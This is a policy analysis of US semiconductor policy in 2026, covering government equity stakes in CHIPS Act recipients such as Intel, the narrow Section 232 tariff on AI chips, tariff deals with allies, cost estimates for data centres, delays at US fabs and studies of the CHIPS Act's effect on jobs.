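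The government's stake in Intel was worth about $61 billion when the company's shares reached a record on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November, as Phillips (2026) calculated in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*. Both figures include the shares in escrow. Even at the lower value, the stake was worth more than two and a half times the $8.9 billion that the government agreed to pay out.

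### Which of the later deals are final?

After the Intel deal, Commerce began asking for shares at the time it made an award. GAO found that Commerce now considers how much equity a company offers when it sets the size of a manufacturing grant, which it had not done before. Most of the recipients are much smaller than Intel, and some do not make chips. USA Rare Earth, for example, plans to mine and process minerals in Texas and make magnets in Oklahoma and South Carolina.

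Much of the new money comes from the act's research fund. Commerce cancelled $7.8 billion of research awards made under Biden, including $7.4 billion for Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Commerce now uses the fund for deals with individual companies. The first was with xLight, a start-up whose executive chairman is Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive. xLight wants to use a particle accelerator as the light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography.

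A company usually signs a letter of intent first, which is no more binding than the Biden administration's preliminary memoranda. Commerce signed nine such letters with quantum computing companies in May 2026, worth about $2 billion in total. Five of these awards became final on 8 September, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*. Atom Computing's award became final on 13 November, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (2026), and Diraq's on 24 November.

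The table shows the status of the main deals in early December 2026. Amounts are upper limits.

| Recipient | CHIPS money | Status | Shares for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $8.9 billion | Final | 9.9% |
| xLight | $150 million | Final | Yes |
| USA Rare Earth | $277 million grant, $1.3 billion loan | Final | Equity worth $277 million, warrants worth about $302 million |
| Crucible Metals | $210 million | Final | Yes, from its affiliates |
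| Vulcan Elements | $50 million | Final | Yes |
| SandboxAQ | $500 million | Final | Yes |
| I-Pulse | $250 million | Final | Yes |
| Seven quantum computing companies | $913 million | Final | Yes |
| Seven companies, July 2026 | $874 million | Letters of intent | Required from each |
| Four companies, October 2026 | $389 million | Letters of intent | Not announced |

The companies in the July group make parts of AI computers other than the processor. GlobalFoundries would receive $300 million to place optical links beside AI processors, Kepler would receive $245 million for a new kind of AI memory, and Multibeam would receive $140 million for advanced packaging, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government owned none of its stock. It has now agreed to give the Commerce Department a stake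 of about 1%, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *LOI for CHIPS R&D award advances the optical technologies powering AI*.

In *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, Cytera (2026) welcomes the July awards because they support small companies at bottlenecks in the AI hardware supply chain. He also credits the awards with avoiding permanent state ownership, but that claim is harder to accept because the announcement gives no date for selling the stakes.

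The October group consists of two fusion energy companies (Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems), the chip start-up Vertical Semiconductor and the quartz producer Sibelco, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). Research applicants know that Commerce may ask them for equity, so these companies may still have to provide it.

### Did Congress allow this?

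The CHIPS Act does not expressly allow the Commerce Department to take shares in return for a grant, but it does not forbid it either. Harrell (2025) writes in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* that the administration is probably relying on Commerce's power to make "other transactions" on terms the department considers appropriate. He thinks this is a broad but plausible reading of the law.

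Senator Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who drafted the foundation of the act, has said it was never intended to let the government take a major stake in Intel or any other large company (Nazzaro 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). Critics also point out that the Senate did not adopt a 2022 amendment by Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have made recipients give the government equity or warrants. This is weak evidence that Congress meant to rule out equity stakes, because a senator can oppose requiring equity in every deal without wanting to ban it.

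Harrell's more serious objection is that Commerce paid Intel ahead of its milestones and excused it from much of the building that Congress meant to encourage. The government therefore has shares instead of a contractual right to new factories. Harrell thinks the deal probably still complies with the letter of the law because Intel had done some construction, but he doubts it fits the law's purpose.

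The administration's treatment of Natcast looks inconsistent with this broad reading. The Department of Justice (2025) concluded that Commerce had created Natcast illegally, partly because nothing in the CHIPS Act authorised it. But the opinion is based on a 1945 law that requires Congress's express permission before an agency sets up or acquires a corporation to act on its behalf. Harrell thinks the same law might limit majority stakes, but the government owns less than a tenth of Intel.

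Companies that agreed to give up shares are unlikely to sue, so the legal question may reach a court only through their shareholders. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, has sued the company's board and the Commerce Department, claiming the directors gave in to extortion. Court papers include Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" (Stan 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). According to a summary given to the directors, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, and the directors approved the deal two days later.

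Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and obtained better terms, including immediate payment. A federal court is due to hear the case on 10 December. Intel warned investors in 2025 that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the deal unauthorised and void.

### Do taxpayers gain?

Lutnick overstated the case when he complained that Biden's grants gave taxpayers nothing in return (*US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). Agreements covering 27 of the first 40 projects included profit-sharing, although GAO found that Commerce wanted it mainly to discourage companies from understating their forecasts. Commerce gave up its profit-sharing with Intel when it took the shares.

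Trump said that the government paid nothing for its Intel stock. That is roughly true if Intel would have met its milestones anyway, because the government would have owed Intel the same money without getting shares. If Intel would have missed them, the government could have kept the $5.7 billion it spent on the shares. Intel's delays make it hard to rule out that it would have missed them.

*The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that a company that pays for its grant in shares gets less help with the higher cost of an American fab. USA Rare Earth gave the government shares worth exactly as much as its grant, so the grant was in effect a sale of stock. In the earlier hypothetical example, a 35% tax credit and a $2 billion grant closed the cost gap between a fab in Arizona and one in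 Taiwan. If the company has to hand over $2 billion of shares for the grant, its owners are still $2 billion worse off than if it had built in Taiwan.

Equity makes more sense for a company that has trouble raising money at all, which could describe a start-up such as xLight and perhaps Intel in 2025, after its share price fell 60% in 2024. Equity does little to persuade a healthy company to choose a more expensive location. According to Harrell, Biden's officials did not ask for shares partly because they expected most chipmakers to refuse the money and keep building in Asia.

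According to a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Intel got the money with "no meaningful strings attached". The China guardrails and buyback limits are real conditions, but they do not require Intel to build anything. The government's interests as a shareholder may conflict with the purpose of the CHIPS Act. If Intel cancelled an unprofitable American fab, its share price might rise, and the Treasury would gain on paper from the kind of decision that Congress was paying companies to avoid.

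The US government has owned parts of companies before, usually during a crisis. It took stakes in banks and General Motors in 2008 and 2009 and warrants in airlines during the pandemic, and it generally planned to sell when the crisis had passed. The Intel agreement has let the government sell its shares through public offerings since late August 2026, but Intel's summary of the terms includes no deadline for selling.

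The risk of favouritism grows as the government takes more stakes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, a former Pentagon head of industrial policy counts about 30 such deals across the government and finds little public detail on how officials structured them. The former official still thinks state ownership can help in industries that markets neglect, such as rare earth magnets, but wants Congress to write rules against conflicts of interest and political patronage.

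### What does it mean for allied companies?

Intel competes for foundry customers with TSMC and Samsung, and all three have contracts with the Commerce Department. Commerce decides whether TSMC and Samsung have met their milestones, and it has seen their finances and plans. It also licenses exports and investigates chip imports for possible tariffs. At November's prices, a 10% rise in Intel's shares would add about $2.4 billion to the value of the government's stake, roughly half of Samsung's grant.

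This conflict of interest does not prove that Commerce has favoured Intel, but Shapiro told the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The following month Nvidia, which needs Washington's permission to sell advanced chips to China, agreed to work with Intel on products for its AI systems. Nvidia may have had purely commercial reasons, but a rival foundry would find it hard to tell whether it did.

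Samsung probably has more to fear than TSMC, whose advanced production lines are full. Samsung and Intel are competing for orders from companies that want a second supplier, so encouragement from the US government could decide a contract. In Europe, xLight's technology could replace the light source in ASML's machines, including Trumpf's lasers. Intel, which made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, has warned investors that foreign subsidy laws could apply to it and that foreign governments and competitors might react badly.

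In August 2025 Lutnick was looking into government stakes in TSMC, Samsung and Micron, according to The Japan Times (2025). Days later an unnamed official said that the government would not ask for shares from companies that were increasing their American investment, such as TSMC and Micron, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Trump Won’t Seek Equity From Chipmakers With US Investment Plans* (2025). That assurance did not clearly cover Samsung, which had not announced an increase. There is no public record of Samsung giving up shares, but the company with the warrant, which GAO did not name, could be foreign or American.

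The equity terms of more recent awards to foreign companies vary. By mid-July 2026 Commerce had finalized a $225 million award to Bosch for a silicon-carbide chip factory in California, and GAO mentions no equity in the deal. Diraq, a quantum computing company founded in Australia, won up to $38 million, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026). Commerce had required a minority stake in every company in its group of recipients.

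## How do the US chip tariffs work, and what do they ask of allies?

Trump told Congress in March 2025 to scrap the CHIPS Act and wanted to use tariffs instead. More than a year and a half later, his government taxes very few chips. Its only tariff on AI chips, which took effect on 15 January 2026, is 25%, applies to a handful of models and exempts almost every American buyer. But officials have been preparing a much wider tariff the whole time, and the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have all bargained for protection against it.

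### From investigation to proclamation

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows a president to restrict imports on national security grounds without a vote in Congress. The Commerce Department must first investigate, in consultation with the Defense Department, and has 270 days to tell the president whether imports of a product threaten national security. If it finds that they do, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do. He may set tariffs or quotas, or negotiate with the exporting countries. If the negotiations produce no agreement within 180 days, he may take other measures. The act sets no maximum tariff rate and no expiry date for the restrictions.

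Commerce began investigating chips, the machines that make them and the products that contain them on 1 April 2025. It reported on 22 December, and Trump signed a proclamation on 14 January 2026. According to *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) in the Federal Register, Commerce recommended a two-phase response. The government would first tax "a very narrow category" of chips while it negotiated with other countries. It would then impose a broader tariff at a "significant" rate, with discounts for companies that invest in American production. The 180 days for reaching agreements ended on 13 July 2026, so Trump can impose the broader tariff if he judges that the talks have not removed the threat to national security.

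Section 232 tariffs have proved more durable than some of Trump's other tariffs. His "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025, based on an emergency powers law, lost their legal basis, and the administration turned to the Trade Act of 1974. Taiwan now faces a general rate of 10%, according to TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路，專家：對半導體產業影響有限* (2026), and Japan and South Korea face rates in the same range. Trump has used Section 232 on about a dozen products, including cars, steel, copper and medicines.

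In August 2026 Trump added a 15% tariff and minimum prices for polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make wafers and solar panels. This tariff helps allied companies as well as American ones. The United States has two polysilicon factories. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips* (2026), Wacker of Germany owns one, and Corning shares the other, Hemlock, with a Japanese company.

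### Two narrow bands

The January tariff covers a chip only if both its computing power and its memory speed fall within set limits. The annex to the proclamation measures computing power as "total processing performance", the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800.

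The tariff covers chips in two bands of total processing performance. The first runs from 14,000 to 17,500, for chips that exchange between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second with their memory. It includes Nvidia's H200, which exchanges 4,800. The second runs from 20,800 to 21,100, with memory speeds of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes a second, and includes AMD's MI325X. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives these two chips as examples.

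The tariff does not cover some chips that are very similar to those it does. Nvidia's older H100 does as much arithmetic as the H200, but its memory is too slow for the band. Blackwell, which American data centres have been buying in large numbers, is more than twice as fast as the H200 and lies above both bands. The tariff also applies to circuit boards and servers that contain a covered chip, under three customs headings for computers and their parts (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*).

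Even an H200 usually enters the country free of the tariff. The proclamation exempts chips for seven uses:

- data centres in the United States
- repairs and replacements carried out there
- research and development
- start-ups
- consumer products outside data centres
- civilian industry outside data centres
- the public sector

The commerce secretary may exempt other uses that he thinks strengthen the American supply chain. The same H200 can therefore incur a 25% tariff or none, depending on how the buyer will use it.

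### Why tax chips on their way to China?

After those exceptions, the tariff falls mainly on chips that enter the United States and leave again. The law firm White & Case, in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, describes it as applying to chips "not intended for use in the United States". In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 in China if the US government took 25% of the sales, and the government collects that share through the tariff.

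TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip for a Chinese customer would not normally pass through the United States, but American export rules require an independent laboratory to test it there. If Nvidia declares a chip at $30,000, for example, it owes $7,500 when the chip enters. Importers can usually reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund called drawback. The proclamation rules that out, as the accounting firm EY (2026) warned its clients, so the US Treasury keeps the $7,500 when the chip goes on to China.

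This roundabout method has a legal advantage, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but it makes the official reason for the tariff somewhat unconvincing. The proclamation never mentions China. It treats imports of AI chips as a threat when they do not help build the American technology supply chain, which does not fit well with taxing chips that spend a few days in an American laboratory.

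### How little AI hardware it reached

The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, the customs category that includes AI servers, in the first half of 2026. Importers paid the tariff on hardly any of these goods, according to Hsiao (2026), *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. A 25% tariff on all of them would have come to about $35.8 billion, more than the $30.7 billion that Commerce granted to chipmakers under the CHIPS Act.

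Hsiao credits the data-centre exemption with limiting the tariff's cost to American AI companies, but the narrow range of chips covered matters at least as much. If Trump ended only the exemption, data centres could still import Blackwells without paying the tariff. It would become a serious cost for those companies only if he also extended it to a wider range of chips or to all servers.

### The wider tariff

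The proclamation gave the commerce secretary until 1 July 2026 to report on the market for data-centre chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. The department had not published a report by 27 August, according to Stan. That day Politico reported that officials were considering a second round of tariffs on products that contain chips, including laptops, games consoles and servers.

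Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* reports that Lutnick favoured letting each company import a volume of chips duty-free, in proportion to the production it had committed to in the United States. Commerce officials had said privately that the January exemptions, including the one for data centres, might not continue. They were discussing a phase-in period, and the plan could still change.

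Lutnick confirmed the general idea on television on 2 September, promising a "targeted, thoughtful tariff policy" under which "if you build here, you don't pay" (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). He had offered a cruder version in August 2025, when Trump was threatening a 100% tariff. Under that version, a company would file its commitment with the Commerce Department, and its auditor would check that construction went ahead (Raffetto, *Lutnick*, 2025).

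As of early December 2026, Trump has not imposed the wider tariff. After helping break ground for a new TSMC plant in Phoenix on 4 December, he warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, links that threat to a separate case against South Korea. The US Trade Representative has found that Korean manufacturing has excess capacity and has proposed considering extra duties of up to 25% on Korean goods. It cites two Korean companies, plainly Samsung and SK hynix, that sell over 70% of the world's DRAM.

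The proposed duties would nevertheless exclude IT equipment and chips, which Section 232 already covers, according to 안 (2026), in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*. Other Korean exporters would pay the duties, but for Samsung and SK hynix the terms of any wider Section 232 tariff matter far more.

### What did the allies negotiate?

In a joint statement with the EU in August 2025, the United States committed to keep its total duty on EU chips at or below 15%, whatever rate it sets for other countries under Section 232. The Commerce Department's investigation also covers chipmaking machines, the main business of the Dutch company ASML, but the statement does not mention them.

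Japan's government announced in July 2025 that the United States would not treat its chips worse than those of other countries, which in practice should mean the EU's 15% tariff rate. South Korea's agreement, from November 2025, is more carefully worded. It promises terms for chips and chipmaking equipment no less favourable than those in any later agreement with a partner whose chip trade is at least as large as Korea's. The United States decides which partners qualify, but Taiwan is the only obvious candidate, so South Korea's terms in effect depended on an agreement that did not yet exist.

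That agreement came on 15 January 2026, the day after the proclamation. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore US Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* calls it a "tariffs-for-investment" framework. The agreement includes large investment pledges and sets a quota for each Taiwanese company that builds chip capacity in the United States. While an approved project is under construction, the company may import 2.5 times the capacity it plans there without paying Section 232 duties. The quota falls to 1.5 times the new capacity once the project is complete. The company pays a reduced rate on imports above the quota.

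Suppose a Taiwanese foundry sells American customers 60,000 wafers a month, each worth $20,000, and plans an American fab that will make 20,000 wafers a month. Suppose also that Trump sets the wider tariff at 25% and the reduced rate is 15%.

| | Made in the US | Imported | Duty-free quota | Wafers that pay | Monthly duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No American fab | 0 | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 | $300 million |
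| Fab under construction | 0 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | $30 million |
| Fab complete | 20,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | $30 million |

Under the two multipliers, the company can sell the same amount in the United States without duty after the fab opens, because the quota shrinks by 20,000 wafers and the fab supplies 20,000. It also saves 90% of its tariff bill years before the fab makes any chips. If it raised its plan to 24,000 wafers, the quota during construction would cover all its imports and it would pay no tariff. Companies therefore have a reason to promise more than they are sure to build. Commerce's power to approve the construction period is the main check on that.

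If a company used this quota fully, Taiwan would still supply 60% of its duty-free chips, and 40% would be made in America. That is a modest but realistic target for a policy that aims to end dependence on the Taiwan Strait.

The quota will be harder to apply to chips that arrive inside other products. About 80% of US chip imports arrive this way, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. A server that Foxconn assembles in Mexico may contain processors from TSMC and memory from SK hynix, and customs officers would have to decide whose quota it counts against.

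The promise to Korea raises a similar difficulty. If "no less favourable" means the same quota, Samsung can count its fab in Texas. SK hynix's $4 billion plant in Indiana, due to reach mass production in the second half of 2029, will package memory but not fabricate it, so the same quota would help the company little if only fabrication counts.

Car tariffs give some reason to think the ceilings would hold. Trump's Section 232 tariff on cars is 25%, but the rate is 15% for cars from the EU, Japan and South Korea under their trade agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*, updated in September 2026.

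### What would a wider tariff cost?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that applying semiconductor tariffs to data centres would cost the US $90 billion a year. Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which would pay much of the tariff. CCIA's own chief economist, Trevor Wagener, produced the figure in *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026).

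Wagener estimates that a 25% tariff on both chips and servers would amount to 15.6% of the cost of building a data centre. Computing equipment makes up 78% of data-centre spending, and he assumes that the United States imports 80% of that equipment (0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.156). He also assumes that buyers bear the whole tariff, so they would pay $351 billion on planned spending of $2.25 trillion from 2026 to 2030, or about $70 billion a year.

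The $90 billion is instead an estimate of the construction that would not happen. Wagener assumes that companies would cancel, postpone beyond 2030 or move abroad 10% of the projects that big cloud companies pay for themselves, 40% of those by developers who rely on borrowing, and 20% of the rest. Weighted by size, these shares come to 20% of all planned spending, or $450 billion over five years, an average of $90 billion a year. He counts each lost dollar of construction as a dollar of lost GDP and uses a standard rule of thumb about output and unemployment to estimate that 243,000 jobs would be lost.

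The 10%, 40% and 20% are judgements rather than measurements, though the total is not unreasonable. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) assumes that purchases of computing equipment fall by 1.15% for each 1% rise in price. On that assumption, a 15.6% price rise would reduce purchases by about 18%.

Both calculations fit a normal market better than the present one. Memory prices have soared over the past year, and customers have kept buying. A company that cannot get enough chips at today's prices might pay the tariff and build anyway. Nvidia, with a gross margin of around 75%, could also absorb part of the tariff. Wagener also leaves out how the government might use the revenue.

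His results depend heavily on the design of the tariff:

| Tariff | Tax on data-centre construction | GDP loss per year | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, servers included | 15.6% | $90 billion | 243,000 |
| 10%, servers included | 6.2% | $45 billion | 122,000 |
| 25%, servers exempt | 4.7% | $36 billion | 98,000 |
| 10%, servers exempt | 1.9% | $16 billion | 43,000 |

None of these cases includes relief for companies that build in the United States, which is central to Lutnick's plan. CSIS considers a tariff with this relief and concludes that it would add very little to the cost of data centres, because TSMC, Nvidia and the large cloud companies have all committed to American manufacturing. CCIA funded the CSIS research too, and the finding is more persuasive because it weakens CCIA's case.

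CSIS estimates that a 100% tariff on all chips and the products containing them would add $1.4 trillion to data-centre costs by 2030. But that is about the value of all the chips in those data centres, and the same brief assumes that the United States imports only 60% of them, which would put the extra cost nearer $0.9 trillion. American Action Forum's *A Semi Semiconductor Tariff* estimates that a 25% tariff with generous exemptions would raise costs by $4 billion. The cost of a wider tariff would depend mostly on who is exempt.

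### The government's case

Commerce starts its case for the tariffs with US dependence on foreign chips. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10% of those it needs, and it relies on chips for radar, missiles, power grids and hospital equipment. A tariff narrows the cost gap by raising the price of imports, whereas a subsidy lowers the cost of producing in the United States. In the earlier hypothetical example, the fab cost $30 billion in Taiwan and $39 billion in Arizona. A 25% tariff would raise the price of the Taiwanese output to the equivalent of $37.5 billion, closing most of the gap without Treasury spending.

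Chip buyers, rather than taxpayers, pay for a tariff, including buyers of chips that no American factory makes. A tax credit helps an Arizona fab in every market, but a tariff doesn't help it sell abroad, where its chips still compete with cheaper ones from Taiwan.

The administration can also argue that the tariff threat works without being carried out. In August, White House spokesman Kush Desai credited Trump's policies with "hundreds of billions of dollars of investments" in chips (Oladimeji, 2026, *Trump Admin Considers Semiconductor Tariffs On Data Center Servers*). The timing of Taiwan's agreement lends him some support, since its quota is valuable only if a wider tariff is coming. It is harder to tell how much of the investment resulted from the threat, because AI demand and the 35% tax credit also encouraged companies to invest.

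Industry's best argument against the tariffs is that new American fabs take too long to build. CSIS finds that a fab takes over three years from its permits to its first chips, so a tariff imposed now would tax imports that American fabs could not replace until about 2030. CSIS recommends exempting data-centre chips for five years and then phasing in tariffs as American capacity reaches set levels. The January exemption suggests that the administration accepted part of this argument.

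The delay also makes the tariff threat less credible. Trump's term ends in January 2029, before a fab that applies for permits today will probably open, and his successor could cancel the tariff by proclamation. A company that expects this has little reason to build a fab just to avoid the tariff. The Taiwanese quota reduces this problem by giving its largest benefit during construction, while Trump is still in office.

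## Has US policy brought chip production home?

TSMC has been making advanced processors in volume in Arizona since late 2024, and Intel has been doing so since late 2025. This is real progress, because in 2022 the United States had none of the world's most advanced fabrication capacity. But most of the other large plants that the CHIPS Act supports are behind schedule, and the country still cannot make a complete AI accelerator. It is also hard to tell how much of the progress is due to the act, because several companies announced their fabs before Congress passed it and demand for AI chips has since soared.

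### What is running and what is late

The table compares the start dates that companies first gave for their main projects with their latest ones.

| Project | Product | First planned start | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix, first fab | 4-nanometre processors | 2024 | Started late 2024 |
| TSMC, Phoenix, second fab | 3-nanometre processors | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC, Phoenix, third fab | Processors at 2 nanometres and below | End of the decade | End of the decade |
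| Intel, Arizona (Fab 52) | Processors | 2024 | Started late 2025 |
| Intel, Ohio, first fab | Processors | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Processors | 2024 | 2026, as of October 2025 |
| Micron, Clay, New York | Memory | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 |
| SK hynix, Indiana | Packaging of high-bandwidth memory | 2028 | Second half of 2029 |
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | Advanced packaging | 2027 | 2028 |

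TSMC's first Phoenix fab is the clearest success. In July 2023 the company postponed production there to 2025, but it started in late 2024. The fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Apple says the fab is making more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The fab can also make AI processors, and in October 2025 Nvidia unveiled the first Blackwell wafer from Phoenix.

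TSMC announced the second fab in December 2022 for production in 2026, then postponed it, and NIST's page on the award lists 2028. In January 2026 the company's chairman, C.C. Wei, moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers had asked for faster production, according to Focus Taiwan. He has since narrowed it to the third quarter, about a year later than TSMC's original plan. TSMC finished the building in 2025, but it still has to install the machines and get the line to make working chips consistently, and customers have to test their designs on it.

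TSMC broke ground on a fifth Phoenix fab on 4 December 2026, without giving a production date. At the ceremony, Trump said TSMC was investing $365 billion in Arizona. TSMC says the figure is $265 billion, including $100 billion it added in July. Its $6.6 billion grant now covers about 2.5% of the planned investment.

Intel is also equipping a second new fab in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. Its Ohio project has the latest completion dates. Intel plans to finish the first building in 2030 and another in 2031, according to EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel’s Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* (2026).

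Samsung announced its fab in Taylor in November 2021. It postponed full production from 2024 to 2025, then missed that date too. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla, which finally gave the fab a large customer.

### Why are the fabs late?

Companies have blamed the government for some of the delays. TSMC cited uncertainty about its CHIPS Act award when it postponed its second fab in January 2024, and industry media reported that Samsung was pressing Washington to pay out faster, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both companies were negotiating awards at the time, so they had an interest in blaming slow funding. GlobalFoundries' behaviour is stronger evidence that funding affected construction schedules. It committed to a second fab in Malta, New York, in July 2021, but six months later local media reported that it was waiting for Congress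 to pass the act before submitting construction plans.

A shortage of workers who knew how to install chipmaking equipment delayed TSMC's first fab in Arizona. The state's building unions objected when the company proposed to bring workers from Taiwan. Under a settlement in December 2023, TSMC agreed to support a training programme, and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad.

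Environmental permits have mattered most for Micron. Congress exempted many CHIPS projects from federal environmental review in 2024, but Micron still needed a review because it plans to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands. It started construction in January 2026 and has since faced legal challenges. The county government instead blames labour and supply shortages for the new opening date, and Micron told local media that it based the schedule on how long other fabs, such as TSMC's, took. Amkor moved its planned packaging plant to another site in Peoria, partly because residents feared that industrial chemicals would reach farms and the local water supply. The city attributes the move to market demand and a larger project.

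Weak customer demand probably explains the longest delay, at Intel's Ohio fab. Intel cited market demand when it postponed the fab to 2030, and in July 2025 it said it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. According to *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (Vugrincic, 2026), Intel is still adjusting the schedule to demand. TSMC, which had a smaller grant and worked under the same federal rules, brought a fab forward because its customers were asking for chips.

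Intel's caution may have been a mistake. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that the company cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. A company that waits for orders before building a fab will be years late if demand jumps, which is one of the better reasons for a government to pay it to build during a slump. Intel's original award tied payments to construction milestones, but the Commerce Department dropped the milestones in 2025 in exchange for shares.

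### Would the companies have built anyway?

TSMC, Intel and Samsung all announced new US fabs before Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022. TSMC chose Arizona in May 2020, a month before senators introduced the first CHIPS bill. Intel announced two new Arizona fabs in March 2021 and chose Ohio in January 2022, and Samsung chose Taylor, Texas, in November 2021. Subsidies may still have influenced these decisions, because federal officials were already negotiating with chipmakers and the companies expected a bill.

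TSMC's spending plans suggest that factors other than the CHIPS grant also mattered. Its planned spending rose from $12 billion in 2020 to $65 billion by April 2024, when it signed its preliminary memorandum, then to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The grant could have contributed to the increase to $65 billion, but it does not easily explain the next $200 billion, because TSMC received no additional grant for it. By then Trump was threatening tariffs and AI companies were competing for chips, and in July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit to 35% for property that enters service from 2026. One company's plans are not enough to show how much each of these contributed.

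Economists have looked for an effect in hiring, where there is more data. Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, used quarterly job records for US counties. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued the study as a working paper in 2026. Its method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in employment in places that a policy should affect and subtracts the change in similar places that it should not affect:

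effect = (change in affected counties) − (change in comparison counties)

The method assumes that employment in both groups would have followed parallel paths without the policy. NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* (2026) summarises the economists' two comparisons. The national totals in the last column are the jobs per county multiplied by the number of affected counties.

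| Affected counties | Comparison counties | Extra chip jobs per county | Extra construction jobs per county | Chip jobs nationally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 with chip plants | 752 with other high-tech industry | 110 (12.7%) | 136 | About 16,400 |
| 83 with fabs | 66 with chip plants but no fab | 180 (11.8%) | 203 | About 14,900 |

One study estimates a total of 30,000 to 46,000 jobs, including those in construction and at suppliers. It found no clear effect on wages in the chip industry or on the total output of the counties studied. In 2021 the SIA, the chipmakers' association, forecast 42,000 new jobs in the chip industry alone.

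Most of the hiring happened before the act became law. It picked up when the Senate took up a forerunner of the act in May 2021 and levelled off around the time Biden signed the final version. Erten and colleagues conclude that companies hired in anticipation of the money. As further evidence, they note that chipmakers' share prices rose more than usual on the day senators introduced the earlier bill and hardly reacted when the act passed.

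Harvard economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich (2025), in *Comments and Discussion*, disputes how much the comparison can show, because the comparison counties had almost no chip jobs to begin with, fewer than 3,000 altogether. The change in those counties is therefore close to zero, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of 110 jobs that is in effect the average increase in counties with chip plants, whatever caused it. The records also leave out about a quarter of the industry's workers, because the government withholds figures that could reveal a single employer's data.

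Chodorow-Reich also compared chipmaking with other high-tech industries and agrees that chip employment grew unusually fast. He doubts that the act was the only reason, since companies were hiring during a worldwide chip shortage and began about three years before the first award. Chip employment in Germany followed a very similar path, apart from jumps that occurred when statisticians reclassified some plants. Erten and colleagues left those jumps in and used Germany as evidence that the American increase was special.

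The shortage may have caused both the hiring and the law. Chodorow-Reich also raises the possibility that the shortage required new capacity somewhere in the world and the promise of subsidies brought it to the United States. This fits GlobalFoundries, which wanted to expand but was waiting for Congress.

In Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight*, a co-author of the hiring study says its results show that companies "aren't simply getting money to do something they would've done anyway". The study cannot really support that claim if its comparison counties do so little. Chip employment also lost most of its gain, rising from about 185,000 to more than 205,000 by early 2023, then falling to about 190,000 by early 2025.

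### What the jobs cost

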